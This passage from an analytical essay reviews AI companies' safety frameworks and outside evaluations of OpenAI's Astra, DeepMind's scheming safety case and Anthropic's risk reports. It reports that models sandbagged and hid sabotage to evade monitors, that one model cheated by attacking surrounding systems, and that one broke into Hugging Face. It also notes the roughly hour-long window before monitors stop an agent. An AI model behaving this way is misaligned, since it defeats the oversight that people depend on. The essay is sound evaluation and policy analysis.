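- September 3: OpenAI released the model, 27 days after the first warning.

This was a real slowdown, and it took a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running the model) being monitored. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the figure leaves out everything OpenAI does not monitor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work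 unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore have about an hour before anyone stops it, which is a long time at the speed software works.

OpenAI did not halt development of Astra, and work that met the new controls continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by" the framework, but the framework used a stronger word for what a Critical model requires. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra.

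OpenAI could reply that Astra was not officially Critical until September 1, and that the safeguards existed by then. That reply depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and it appears not to have published one before the release. The nearest thing is a passage in the September 1 post, which says safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The passage does not specify how well safeguards must perform to meet these goals. For the lower High threshold, by contrast, the 2025 framework has more than a page of required security practices, from encryption to approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure.

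OpenAI may have had a detailed internal standard, and the instruction used the word "specified", not "published". The promised revision of the framework is easier to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun the revision by August 18. But almost four weeks after the release, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its safety practices for training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out the company's safeguards separately for research, internal use and public release.

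The stricter controls may have protected people as well as a full halt would have. But another use of the instruction was to make OpenAI decide what was good enough before it had a nearly finished model it wanted to sell. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI set that standard at the same time as it judged that the controls met it.

The evidence behind the verdict was mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each as good as those in the tests, the chance of getting past the refusals at least once would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The attacker would still face separate detection systems and could lose the account, so the case depends on all these safeguards together.

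OpenAI also built tests modeled on the Hugging Face breach. In these tests, a model given a very hard task could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

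Monitoring is supposed to catch what such tests miss, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It is better at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and could sometimes hide sabotage when they asked for it. OpenAI had seen this mainly when Astra was told to do it. Still, an argument that relies on safeguards is weaker if one of them becomes less effective as the model improves.

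Safeguards are meant to back up a capability assessment, but they can also depend on it. A company that scales its safeguards to a model's measured capabilities will apply too little protection whenever the measurement is too low. As Constantin reported, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

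### A threshold met by forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Using a forecast avoids the late warning that a measured doubling would give, but it leaves outsiders with no measurement to check.

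Under its earlier policies, Anthropic would have had to hold back until the matching safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite removed that obligation, partly because Anthropic believed that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic therefore did not have to stop training when a model met the threshold, but it did have to make a strong argument that the risk was under control. It could no longer do so by saying that AI was not speeding up research enough to matter. In February the company had also promised that outside experts would review some Risk Reports with little or nothing redacted, though it said its models at that time did not yet require this.

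An argument about expected models is hard to write because nobody can try to trick a model that does not exist yet, or measure how well monitors catch it. Anthropic can describe the process that will produce the model, including who checks the code that AI systems write, what those systems can access, and how quickly someone would notice sabotage. It can already test some of this because its current models do part of the work. The rest depends on how well those models' behavior predicts that of their successors.

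## What outside reviewers found

The companies approve their own safety arguments, so outsiders have had to judge how far to trust those arguments. Some have assessed the policies as written, and others have looked for flaws in a single safety argument. A few have seen a company's internal evidence, on terms the company set.

### The policies on paper

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes, reduces and governs risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all failed to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, to name capabilities that would make them pause, or to search systematically for unknown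 risks. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies, so the scores don't exactly describe their current policies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster by default, published a harsher assessment in April 2025. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' public frameworks, all since replaced or revised. They reprinted company sentences with the missing qualifiers added in braces, so that Google's models "reaching" a threshold became models "{assessed as}" reaching it. The edits mark where a framework treats a test result as if it were the ability itself.

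The larger complaint is that the frameworks list dangers without estimating the total risk. Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where you need to avoid the mines you can detect and have some way to survive the ones you can't. They found almost nothing in the frameworks for surviving undetected dangers. Anthropic, for example, promised in its policy to make a "compelling case" that no threat it left untested posed substantial risk, but the same policy left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues argue, it seems correctly, that a low enough estimate of the risk from persuasion would justify leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding would not.

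Collman and colleagues' demand for numbers is more debatable. They want companies to publish probabilities of catastrophe, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and they point out that NASA publishes such estimates for its missions. But NASA has test data and flight records, while an AI company estimating the chance that it has overlooked something must rely mostly on opinion. They reply that a guess can be criticized and updated, whereas companies using the current frameworks assume that whatever those frameworks leave out is safe. That is a fair reply, but readers may easily mistake a guess printed as a percentage for a measurement.

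Collman and colleagues also noticed that Anthropic had deleted a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Ten months later the company dropped the pause commitment too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction to that rewrite was "rather negative" but became more favorable as they studied it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. The pause commitment already depended on what competitors did. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they would rather have a weaker promise that it means to keep.

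Williams and Freund also welcome the new Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and a promise to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards at comparable cost. But they have serious reservations. The roadmap is not binding, and protecting model weights against state-backed attackers is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review only if a model passes a very high capability threshold and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

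### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Some reviewers have examined safety arguments directly, since even a well-designed policy can lead to a bad one. Google DeepMind made this possible by publishing a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm this way. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities, so Google concluded that it could not do such harm.

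*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument using a method called Assurance 2.0. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim, and accept the claim only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from public documents, although Google clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

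Many of the problems were in the wording of the claim. Google had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Google also had not explained whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a few research teams or throughout a company of about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail. The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on the scope of deployment.

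The reviewers then questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or data to support this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

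Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents. CrowdStrike is still a strong example because a saboteur with the same access would have needed to get only one bad update past the usual checks. A model that writes or approves such updates might not need to avoid detection for long.

The tests supported less than Google claimed. Barrett and colleagues found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the relevant abilities on Google's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. Google had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. Some of the stealth tests also overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of separate tests would have. Awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so Google has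 a commercial reason to build that ability, even though the case relies on the model lacking it. The reviewers wanted Google to specify which observations would invalidate the case.

These objections greatly narrow the conclusion. Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, but the evidence mainly shows that the model did badly on a particular set of tests. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, even though they could not tell whether Google had used it for one or had meant it as research. That may be harsh on work they also call unusually explicit. But Google's framework now requires safety cases before general release in some circumstances, and the stricter standard is right for those.

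### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. It tended to agree with the company's conclusion but to find the argument for it too weak.

In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR mainly disagreed with the company about whether its alignment tests were sensitive enough to find bad behavior. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. METR's May 2026 review covered Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey about its own use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed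 with it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) that it had missed for eleven months.

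Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

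This is a serious problem for a company whose models keep improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody can rule out a 20% chance that a model has harmful goals, and that a model with such goals would have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.02%. If the next model is no better aligned but would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if its goals were harmful, the risk rises to 1%, fifty times higher. Last year's alignment argument would be as convincing as before, but the risk would no longer be low.

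The increase might also be hard to detect. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Models also now score too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its August argument, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up. Limited capability may have been a good reason to call the risk low in July 2026, but it has to be established again for each new model, with tests that are becoming less informative.

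### What the evaluators could see and publish

METR's findings also depend on what Anthropic lets it see and publish. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and relied mostly on information from Anthropic for its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Two months later, it had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

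| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 1 (METR) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 20 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
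| Research acceleration, November 5 (METR) | The private Risk Report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw fairly little in October but could publish everything it wrote. Although it saw far more in November, it had to leave out most of its best evidence.

In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate is not directly comparable to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, because it covers only well-specified tasks and the threshold, as worded in February, used 2018–2024 as its baseline. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had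 been low, but thought that the August report had understated the acceleration and that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the main threshold.

Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its own research could increase the danger. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted information. But readers have to trust METR about the most important evidence, and even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

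This much secrecy is avoidable. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

Since October, some evaluators have worked inside the companies. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese-language news report by 春夏冬, says that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,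 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company to count as independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges suggested that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

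METR's published work seems independent. METR called Anthropic's argument far from adequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because it reviews by invitation and can only report what it finds, while a bank supervisor has legal powers.

Even an evaluator with full authority would need something definite to check. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks the discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies do not usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those benchmarks.

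### What assurance specialists would expect

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI mostly leave out evidence about how the developer built the model. In industries with a longer history of safety cases, much of the evidence is of this kind. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design and manufacture, as well as its test results. AI developers finish a model, look for dangerous behavior, and treat not finding any as the main reason to release it. A fuller case would begin before training and continue until the company retired the model. It might explain what the developer did to keep weapons knowledge out of the model, or why it chose a design whose reasoning people can follow.

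Feakins and colleagues also criticize the structure of the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn of what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision someone has already made. They mainly criticize the research literature on AI safety cases, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have drawn on that literature in their frameworks.

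Barrett and colleagues likewise wanted evidence about Google's processes and organization alongside its tests of the model, as is required in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. They cite 2025 work by the assurance specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to argue that tests of a black box's behavior cannot by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision. Better tests would not fully answer this objection. OpenAI's September proposal to write safety cases before training runs is at least a step in the direction the specialists recommend.

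The companies say that the science is immature and that they will revise their policies as it develops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has also argued that broader outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answer that a commitment to work with such organizations would help create them.

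The reviewers mostly agree that the science is immature. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google, and Williams and Freund think settling on one approach too early would be a mistake. Immature science explains why a company cannot make a stronger case, but it does not strengthen the existing case and is a reason to claim less.
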